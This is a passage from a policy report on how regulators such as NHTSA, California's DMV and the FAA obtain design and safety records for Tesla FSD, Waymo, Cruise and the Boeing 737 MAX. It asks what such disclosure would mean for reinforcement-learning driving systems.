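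The order reveals little about how the car decides what to do. The standards it names cover controls, gear display, lights, mirrors and brakes. A car could meet all of them even if its software had been trained with rewards for running red lights. NHTSA has begun work on eight new rules to accommodate automated vehicles, but the subjects it lists are brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors.

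### How long Tesla had to answer

NHTSA gave Tesla more time in all three cases.

| Demand | Sent | First deadline | Last deadline recorded | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD and traffic law | December 3, 2025 | January 19, 2026 | April 13, 2026, for tests and changes | 131 |
| FSD in poor visibility | July 2, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | September 23, 2026, for 8 of the 24 requests | 83 |
| Cybercab certification | September 10, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | October 30, 2026 | 50 |

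These dates are deadlines, and Tesla may have answered the two FSD letters earlier or later. Tesla asked for eight extra weeks to answer the Cybercab order, got about four, and had answered by early November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

The design records took Tesla the longest to produce. For the December letter, Tesla asked for six more weeks to provide records of its tests and changes, citing the volume of data, and NHTSA agreed the same day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) also records an agreement that Tesla could limit its answers about tests and changes to FSD (Supervised), the product's current name. The original letter had covered every version, including the earlier FSD (Beta). Tesla's answers could therefore omit a decision from the beta years that still shapes the software.

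In the December letter, NHTSA had also asked about changes that Tesla might release within 120 days. If that period began on the date of the letter, it ended on April 2, eleven days before Tesla's answer was due, so the agency would have been reading about planned changes that were already on the road.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the eight postponed requests in the July letter included those for the tests, the changes and the papers behind "Radar Saves Us". Tesla did not ask for more time on Request 15, so the thresholds, error counts and training samples remained due on August 12. Figures that engineers already keep in a database are presumably quicker to produce than the emails behind a decision, so an authority that needs records quickly might do well to request the figures first.

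### What NHTSA did not ask for

None of the 35 requests in the two FSD letters mentions a reward function, a training objective or reinforcement learning. The Cybercab order concerns the car's certificate, not how its software was trained.

NHTSA could still have received such a record. If Tesla had changed a training objective to stop cars running red lights, Request 9 of the December letter would cover the change, the reason for it and the related documents. But an objective that had never changed would not appear in a list of changes. Tesla might have described it in response to the request for a "theory of operation", but the detailed list in that request covers signals, maps, warnings and driver attention, and a company could answer every item without saying what the software had been trained to achieve.

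The gap matters because the same violation can have different causes. Suppose an FSD car runs a red light. The software may have mistaken the light for green, in which case Tesla should look at its cameras and training images. Or it may have recognised the red light and planned to cross anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded progress too much and penalised violations too little, or because it copied human drivers who run red lights.

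NHTSA's 30-second timelines would help officials distinguish a perception failure from a bad plan. To explain a bad plan, officials would also need to know what the training had rewarded. Without that, they could not apply any of the checks that Knox and colleagues used on published reward functions, or calculate the highest crash rate at which driving would still score higher than staying parked. They also would not know how far ahead the system planned, or whether an update that stopped the violations had corrected the objective or only added a separate rule that might fail at an unusual junction.

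Tesla's system may not have had a reward function for NHTSA to request. A system that learns only by imitating recorded driving is trained to match what the human drivers did, so the record that matters is the choice of drivers and clips. But even without knowing the training method, NHTSA could have asked Tesla to state every objective used in training, with its weights and the dates they changed. The answer would have shown whether Tesla used RL.

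### How a company marks its answers as secret

Tesla sent its answers to NHTSA, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask for federal records. Part 512 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations protects a company's secrets. NHTSA set out the procedure for Tesla in July 2026.

1. The company prepares two versions of each file, a complete one and a public one in which it blacks out whatever it claims as confidential.
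2. In the complete version it marks each page that contains such material. It can claim the whole page or put square brackets around single items.
3. It uploads both versions to the portal that the defect investigators use.
4. It sends the chief counsel's office a letter with its reasons, together with a certificate in support of the claim.
5. The investigators and the agency's lawyers can then open both versions.
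6. The chief counsel's office decides whether the claim is justified.

The investigators do not have to wait for the decision on a confidentiality claim, so the claim does not slow the investigation. NHTSA's letter prints the title "Radar Saves Us" in square brackets, which may mean Tesla had claimed even the title as confidential.

The legal basis for withholding the complete version is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, courts generally required a company that had been compelled to hand over information to show that publication would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government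 received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary.

This test depends on how the owner and the government have treated the information, not on the public's interest in reading it. Most companies keep all their engineering files private, so they meet the first condition for nearly everything in them, whether a page describes a valuable algorithm or a known danger.

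### Tesla's reasons

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its files confidential in a letter of November 21, 2025, sent with its first answer in the inquiry into late crash reports. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) states that the files reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and send, and how the company investigates incidents. It argues that competitors could use them to improve their own products and investigations without paying for the work. Tesla cites *Argus Leader* and adds that NHTSA has given it "at least some assurances" of privacy and has long treated such material as confidential. It also says the files contain vehicle identification numbers, which could identify owners.

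Some of the arguments for secrecy are persuasive. A rival that obtained Tesla's thresholds and error counts would avoid a great deal of testing. Secrecy may also help the regulator, because engineers who expected newspapers to publish their memos would write fewer of them. NHTSA might then never have found a document with a title like "Radar Saves Us", because no one would have written it.

Other parts of Tesla's case for secrecy are weaker. Tesla warns that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. This is a worry about embarrassment rather than competition, and it would apply most strongly to records that show a danger. Tesla also asks for secrecy "in perpetuity". A threshold from a program that Tesla replaced years ago would hardly help a competitor, although it could still matter to someone injured by a car that ran the program.

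Rivers reports that the public version of Tesla's Cybercab answer consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Among other things, NHTSA had asked for a photograph of the certification label on a typical car and asked where the cars operate and whether they have an inside mirror. A passenger could learn most of this during a ride. Part 512 lets a company bracket individual items as confidential, so Tesla could have published these answers and kept its engineering analyses secret.

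### The senators' objection, and who can see what

In a 2026 letter from the office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, senators criticize the crash data that Tesla does publish as unreliable. Tesla's cars report crashes over a mobile connection, so a car can't send a report if the crash destroys the equipment, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The senators argue that this produces a "self-selected dataset" that may omit some of the worst incidents and give the public a distorted picture of FSD's safety.

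The main problem is missing data, but secrecy makes it worse. Tesla redacts its detailed crash reports, so outsiders cannot compare them with police records and news stories to notice what is missing. Lambert's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (2026) covers a Model Y that left a motorway in Missouri. Tesla's filing confirms that driver assistance was on, but the public version is redacted. NHTSA is missing data too, because Tesla cannot report a crash it never heard about, and full access to the company's files would not fill that gap.

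NHTSA has much more access than the public to the records that Tesla holds. Its investigators can read Tesla's complete answers, including the pages that Tesla marked as secret. The public can read all of NHTSA's questions, the extension memos and Tesla's reasons for secrecy, because the agency publishes them. From the questions alone, an outsider can learn that "Radar Saves Us" exists, that Tesla counts regressions, and that it removed a warning chime. The public can read much less of the answers, and only one sentence in the Cybercab case.

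NHTSA does not appear to have ruled publicly on the Cybercab claim by early December 2026. If it rejected the claim even in part, Tesla would have to publish more, and other companies would have a reason to mark their files more carefully. For now the claim has little downside for Tesla, since the investigators have the complete file either way.

Other public offices mostly lack access to the confidential material. Under section 30167 of the same title, NHTSA may share it with officials who carry out the vehicle-safety law, and may publish it when the Secretary of Transportation decides that the law's safety purpose requires it. The section does not mention city transport departments or fire crews. Officials in Austin, where the Cybercabs carry passengers, can read only as much of Tesla's answer as the public can, unless Tesla or NHTSA chooses to tell them more.

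## Driverless taxis, emergency crews and California's regulators

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless taxis in the state, so the state can ask for records before a car carries anyone. Waymo, the leading operator, trains its cars partly with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes its case more relevant to RL than Tesla's. However, Waymo is not known to have given its reward function to any public office.

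### What crews meet on the street

On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. These details come from the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators.

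Other encounters involve a single car in the wrong place. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) describes a police officer moving a Waymo to clear the way to a gas explosion. The newsletter *Mid-Summer News* reports that Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled software because it had driven a car into heavy smoke at a fire scene.

On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for a design that is not good enough even when the system works as intended. A car that drives past a flare with working cameras has a functional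 insufficiency rather than a fault such as a dead camera, and the explanation should be somewhere in the design records.

NHTSA told developers to prioritize the problem and bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, but it did not ask for any records. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, notes that NHTSA's letter names no company, sets no performance standard and is not binding.

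NHTSA does not appear to have published what the developers proposed. On July 30 it announced a public docket on how driverless cars should deal with emergency crews, as part of its first new guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. In the same package it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years. It is also developing driving tests for autonomous vehicles and hopes to have them by 2028. If a test included a lit flare and a hose across the lane, crews would get answers to some of their questions without anyone reading a design record.

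Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress that would require companies to send an emergency guide to every fire, police and emergency-management agency where their cars operate, and to update it within five days of a material change. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. Fischer's summary of the bill does not list test results or design records among the materials companies would have to provide.

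### The interaction plan

California has required something similar since 2018. A company that wants to run driverless cars must write a law-enforcement interaction plan, which the state now calls a first responder interaction plan. It files a copy with the DMV and supplies the plan to law enforcement. The DMV adopted much more detailed requirements on April 28, 2026. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, a plan must now include:

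- pictures of the car or another way to identify it, and the conditions in which it operates
- an emergency telephone number, instructions for the car's two-way voice link, and a description of the company's remote staff
- how to approach the car safely and tell whether it is driving itself
- how to immobilise it, if it has an override system, and how to drive or move it away
- what powers the car and how to disconnect it
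- where to find the registration, permit and insurance papers

Companies must also update the plan every year and support training for crews, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Before service begins, city governments receive a separate notice that lists the start date, the hours, a contact and every public road the cars will use.

The same rules set deadlines that took effect on July 1, 2026. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. An emergency official can also send a geofencing message, which names an area the cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

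Both deadlines apply to the company's staff, and neither limits how long a car may take to move. A taxi stuck at a dark junction may well stay there even after its operator has answered the telephone and sent the order to leave. A city also has to plan ahead, because a company has 30 business days to supply the information officials need to send their first message. These duties cover only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which excludes the heavy driverless trucks that the new rules allow for the first time.

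California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records a requirement that a remote operator be available to help police whenever a car was operating. An official who read a plan written to meet that requirement would not have expected a 53-minute wait.

### What the crews need to know

An interaction plan contains operating instructions, so a firefighter can learn from it how to stop a car but not why the car drove towards the fire. The car might have mistaken a flare for litter, or its reward might have penalised blocking a lane more than entering a closed one. An engineer would need the design records to tell which. A crew at the roadside would not need them, because it has to deal with the car whatever the cause.

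Operating instructions also raise a secrecy problem that has little to do with competitors, because directions for stopping a car are as useful to a vandal as to a paramedic. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. There is therefore a case for keeping some pages of a plan off the internet, but no good case for withholding them from a fire department.

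Instructions help with only one car at a time. If each of the 1,593 stops during the power cut had needed five minutes of a remote worker's attention, the work would have taken about 133 hours, or 22 people working on nothing else for six hours. The five minutes and the six hours are invented, and many of the cars may have needed no help. But a fire chief planning for the next power cut would want the real figures, and an interaction plan does not provide them.

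California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe to the DMV how it decides how many remote assistants to have on duty. It is harder to find out how often the cars request help. Senator Markey (2026) asked seven companies, and they refused to answer.

Emergency crews' commanders and planners need more detail than an instruction sheet gives, but less than a design file contains. They need to know which features of an emergency scene the car fails to recognise, and from how far away it detects a flare, a hose or a strip of tape. They also need the results of tests at staged scenes, the number of remote staff on duty on the worst night of the year, and a notice whenever a software release changes any of this. A company could provide this information in a few pages without revealing its code, training data or reward weights.

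Someone still has to check those pages against the underlying records, since a company may describe its car too favourably. Few fire departments have staff who could do that, and a permit office is a better place for such staff.

### What the DMV can read

Every application for a deployment permit must now describe the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover "artificial intelligence safety" among other subjects, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it.

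This routine filing has two gaps. One is in the item on system design, which the DMV titled "Non-Proprietary Aspects System Design". A company would almost certainly regard its reward function as proprietary, so it could leave the function out of the item where a reader would look for it.

The other gap is retraining. A company must apply again before it adds a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model or different hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, but not before it retrains its system. It could therefore change how its whole fleet responds to flares without new approval.

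The DMV can fill some of these gaps by requesting more information. It can demand an account of an incident, including the causes, the software version and what the company did to prevent a repeat. After a crash, it can also request camera footage and the software's commands to the brakes and steering. It can suspend the permit of a company that fails to respond. These records mostly show what a car did. A cause such as a badly weighted reward would appear only if the company had found it and chose to describe it fully.

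The DMV's strongest power is over the permit. On November 11, 2026, it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV acted because three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped its freeway service in other states, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

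Transport Topics (2026) reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The DMV concluded in November that the cars were still entering such zones despite Waymo's corrections. To judge the next correction, officials will need to know what the last one changed and why it failed on Highway 101.

The DMV is well placed to get an answer. Under its rules, a company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Waymo cannot sell driverless freeway rides in California until the DMV is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to answer promptly and thoroughly.

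### Waymo's suit over its permit file

Once the DMV holds a file, other people can ask to see it. In 2021 someone used California's public-records law to request Waymo's application for a deployment permit and its correspondence with the DMV about the application. The DMV let Waymo black out whatever Waymo considered a trade secret and released the rest. The requester, whose name did not become public, objected to the redactions. The DMV did not want to defend them and advised Waymo to seek a court order, so Waymo sued the DMV in Sacramento on January 21, 2022.

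The redacted passages included Waymo's answers to DMV officials' questions about how the company would handle emergencies involving its cars, what it would do if a car went where it was not supposed to, and how the cars would navigate San Francisco's tunnels, steep hills and tight curves.

Waymo argued that these answers could show competitors how it had solved problems they still faced. It added that companies would be reluctant to invest in California if the state released their secrets. The argument for release is that the passages describe how cars behave on public streets, and that people who share those streets never agreed to take part. On February 22 the court ruled for Waymo, and the redactions stayed.

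The court did not have to separate the parts of an answer that a rival could copy from the parts that a firefighter could use. An answer about emergencies probably contains both. Waymo's method of detecting an unusual scene may be commercially valuable, but the fact that a car will wait there for remote help has very little commercial value, and crews would benefit from knowing it.

The DMV had the complete file throughout, and the ruling did not prevent it from sharing the file with a fire department. California's public-records law allows one agency to give a confidential record to another that agrees to keep it confidential, and the first agency can still withhold the record from the public.

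### What Cruise left out

Access also depends on how candid a company is. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was designed to move out of traffic. The company recalled 950 cars to correct this. Moving aside after a minor bump is usually right, as is keeping to one lane, which some of the research reward functions rewarded. No public account attributes the design to RL, so the case is only an analogy for RL. But someone reading the design records could have asked beforehand what the car would do if a person was lying under it.

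Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met federal, state and city officials on October 3. The DMV said that it saw video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video to several agencies and let it "speak for itself". The firm also found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

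On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. One of its grounds was that the company had misrepresented safety information. The fines came later:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding the full facts of the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
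| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report in a federal investigation |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits was far more serious. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

The DMV has since widened its grounds for suspension to cover incorrect or misleading information in any submission, including answers to its data requests. Companies must sign the plans and reports in their applications under penalty of perjury. Officials can punish a lack of candour under these rules only after they discover it, and they still need a second source to discover it. In the Cruise case, that source was another agency.

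A recorder in the car could be that second source, but California only requires it to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The most important part of the Cruise crash, the dragging, happened after the collision, so a company could comply with the rule and have no recording of it. The DMV may still ask for any other data that exists.

### Where the records stop

Four kinds of office share the work, and each sees a different part of the file.

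| Office | What it controls | What it normally receives |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Vehicle safety and defects nationwide | Crash and defect reports, and records it demands |
| California DMV | Permits to test and deploy | Safety-case description, interaction plan, crash and defect reports, quarterly data |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Permission to carry paying passengers | Reports on the taxi service |
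| City police and fire departments | The emergency scene | Interaction plan and training |

California's regulators receive many of the records that companies send to federal regulators, because the state requires companies to send it copies. A company that files a defect report with NHTSA must give the DMV a copy the same day. It must also send the DMV the full text of its federal crash reports, including anything the public version leaves out. These requirements do not cover a company's answers in an NHTSA investigation, such as those NHTSA obtained from Tesla.

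Cities receive much less information. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's plan to expand its service. Its evidence included 911 calls about stalled and erratic cars, though it thought these reflected only a fraction of the incidents. The DMV knew little more, as it had been learning about stalled cars from the news and social media.

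Companies now have to send the DMV quarterly reports on cars that get stuck, including whether each one blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or take over the driving. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the December power cut, according to the Assembly committee, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have appeared in such a report. A car that drives through a fire scene without stopping would not appear either.

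Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to create their own record by issuing a notice of noncompliance. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly committee points out that the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the regulator may depend on the company to report its own violation. The notice carries no set penalty. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor has proposed that the city fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews.

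A fire chief's best way to get a design record is probably through the state. The DMV may send a company a formal notice after a credible report from a local agency, and its rules specifically allow it to request records about encounters with emergency crews. A chief who reports that a taxi drove over a hose can therefore prompt the DMV to ask which software version was running, what caused the error and what the company has changed. The company sends its answers to the DMV, and neither provision requires the DMV to tell the chief what it learned.

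## The Boeing 737 MAX: an authority with full access that did not see the change

The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed rules written by hand by Boeing's engineers and did not use reinforcement learning. The case is useful as an analogy because the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had much better access than NHTSA or California's DMV. The FAA examines an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers, and it had the right to see any of Boeing's design documents. It still certified the plane in March 2017 with a safety assessment that covered an earlier, weaker version of the software.

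### What the software did and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and their size and position changed how it flies. In a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification, the nose tended to rise. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

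MCAS could originally act only at high speed, between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. During test flights in 2016, Boeing found that the plane also handled unacceptably when near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The new range was Mach 0.2 to 0.8, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, in which Boeing admitted the facts. That range covers nearly all the speeds at which the plane flies, including those around take-off and landing. Boeing also increased the maximum stabiliser movement in one MCAS activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

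The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, states that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, it would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in about two seconds and the new limit of 2.5 degrees in about nine. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, when the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree. MCAS would have stopped by itself before then under the old limit, but under the new one a pilot who took longer to respond could face more than twice the movement that Boeing had allowed for. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure.

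MCAS also relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and could activate repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed these as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned plane. On October 29, 2018, MCAS activated in error on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, it activated in error on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

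### The version in the safety file

In Revision C of Boeing's MCAS requirements, the software's lookup table held values only for high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the system safety assessment stopped at Revision C. The reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of any later version.

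Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise the assessment when it extended the system to low speeds. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabiliser after each.

Another assumption was in the arithmetic. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in ten million. It took credit for the small chance, one in a thousand, that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly):

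P(failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

The failure itself could therefore be as likely as one in ten thousand. The panel notes that this is not the standard industry approach. The factor of a thousand also depends on when the software can act, so a much wider speed range was a good reason to recalculate it.

Boeing did revise a different document, the hazard assessment, after it made MCAS more powerful. In the revised version, Boeing concluded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could not regain control, which made the event catastrophic. Boeing did not submit this version to the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, which covers a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. This record was the most likely to have been decisive, because an FAA engineer who read it would have learned that MCAS had changed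 and that the passengers' lives could depend on a pilot reacting within seconds.

### How the record travelled

Knowledge of the 2016 change spread unevenly.

| Group | What it knew before the plane entered service |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | The new speed range and power |
| Boeing's technical pilots, who briefed the FAA on training | The old version until November 15, 2016, then the new range |
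| FAA flight-test staff | That MCAS had become more powerful |
| FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment | The old version |
| FAA group that sets pilot training | The old version |
| Airline pilots | Nothing, because their manuals did not mention MCAS |

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who approve documents on the agency's behalf, so much of the paperwork never had to leave Boeing. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. A certification plan sets out how a company will show that part of a design meets the rules. By late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them.

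The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that as well, including review of the document that should have described the increase in MCAS's power. The engineer who recommended the delegation told the inspector general that he had not known about the increase.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objects to how little the FAA was involved in this case, but not to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had to try to settle questions inside the company before taking them to the agency's engineers, and the panel found signs that these employees worked under undue pressure.

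The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers could not easily have worked it out from the file, because many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, the description of MCAS was scattered among them, and the certification plans did not mention its extension to low speeds. The agency also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The panel believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

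The FAA did its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that this was the first time anyone had given them a complete account of the system.

### Poor transmission and concealment

Boeing had an incentive to make MCAS look minor from the start. Airlines would save money if pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX after "Level B" training, which takes a few hours on a tablet, instead of sessions in a full-flight simulator. The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing feature called speed trim.

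*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had approved this plan. Boeing replied that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named it to regulators and called it "new". These accounts can both be true, because the committee agrees that the FAA knew MCAS existed and objects to how Boeing presented it. A regulator with dozens of systems to review will probably spend little time on one that looks like a small addition to an old feature.

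The clearest evidence of concealment comes from late 2016. In June 2015, Boeing had told the FAA's training group, correctly at the time, that MCAS could act only in high-speed wind-up turns. When the group provisionally chose Level B training in August 2016, it did not know that MCAS could now also act at low speed. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX did not know either until November 15, when MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator he was flying. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them.

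Until that day, the training group did not know about the change because of a failure of communication inside Boeing. From then on, the two pilots knew but did not tell the FAA. When an FAA employee asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator session, he did not mention what he had discovered. A week after the session, he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA agreed. Its July 2017 report required no more than Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Boeing accepted responsibility for this conduct in the 2021 agreement, but a Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

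The U.S. Department of Justice did not find the misconduct pervasive at Boeing. It noted that other employees had disclosed the wider speed range to FAA staff responsible for airworthiness. That information evidently did not reach the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment.

The safety engineers and the training group missed the same change for different reasons. The engineers missed it because Boeing left the assessment at Revision C and did not share its revised hazard assessment, and because the FAA's flight-test staff did not pass on what they knew. Boeing's 2021 admission of fraud does not cover that failure. The training group missed the change because two Boeing pilots withheld it. Punishing false statements might deter another pilot from doing the same, but it would do little about an engineer who sincerely believes an old assessment still applies.

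Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The U.S. Department of Justice later found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

### The duty to disclose

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 tells the FAA to require "safety critical information" from any company that holds or wants a new or amended type certificate, the approval of a design, for a large passenger or cargo aircraft. The company must send it to the FAA itself, even where the agency has delegated the related work. FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to carry this out, summarises five categories:

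- how any system works and fails if it can, without a pilot's command, operate something needed to control the plane or affect its path or speed
- how the autopilot and automatic throttle work and fail
- failures or operating conditions that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break FAA rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of the automatic systems above, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

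MCAS clearly falls within the first and fourth. The Act also requires a company to keep its files up to date by reporting any new information, and any change to the design or its analysis, that would "materially alter" what it told the FAA before. The FAA must also set milestones during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

A company that knowingly breaks the duty faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a company's behalf. Losing a certificate may worry a technical pilot more than the fine worries a manufacturer, since Boeing's saving on simulator training was more than 240 times the maximum fine for one violation.

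Congress also barred the FAA, in a related section of the U.S. Code, from delegating the review of a safety assessment for a critical design feature until the agency has validated the underlying assumptions. For MCAS, those assumptions would have included the four-second reaction time.

The FAA published its proposed rule in January 2024, more than three years after the Act. Applicants would have to submit a certification plan with milestones and keep it up to date. Companies with existing certificates would have 90 days to submit any safety critical information they knew of but had not yet submitted. The FAA expects the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already send it much of this material under older rules. The main change is that they would have to identify the material as safety critical, which has some value because the facts about the MAX were scattered across many documents.

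It is unclear whether the FAA has since made the rule final. If it has not, it has to rely largely on the older reporting rules and on what it requests in each project. The Department of Transportation inspector general's page for its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, still lists two of 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft, and the other is to write proper procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training.

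The word "materially" could be a serious weakness in the new duty, because the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. Boeing had judged that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment, and a company that reasoned the same way could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. It would also have a defence against the penalty, which applies only to knowing violations. The milestones partly address this weakness, because they oblige the FAA to look for itself.

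### When a trained system changes after review

The change that extended MCAS to low speeds was an addition to a table of numbers. A developer can make an RL system's safety file obsolete with a similarly simple change. An engineer could quickly double the 10 mph drop allowed between neighbouring speed signs on Interstate 24, or halve the penalty for a collision. A safety file written before either change would still look complete.

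The simplest safeguard would be to compare version numbers. Every test report and safety assessment would state which version it covers, and the authority would reject any that did not cover the version about to enter service. For the MAX, a clerk with no engineering training could have noticed that the assessment covered Revision C and the plane had Revision E. The check works only if the labels are honest, but nobody has to judge whether the change matters.

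Revised design records would reveal less about an RL system than about MCAS. MCAS followed fixed rules, so an engineer who opened the Revision D table would have seen at once that it could act at low speed. Someone who reads a revised reward function knows what the developer now wants but cannot be sure what the retrained system will do. A worse problem for a disclosure duty is that retraining on new data can change a system's behavior even when its reward function and hard limits stay exactly the same. The developer might then honestly report that the design had not changed, so a duty written for RL would have to apply to retraining itself.

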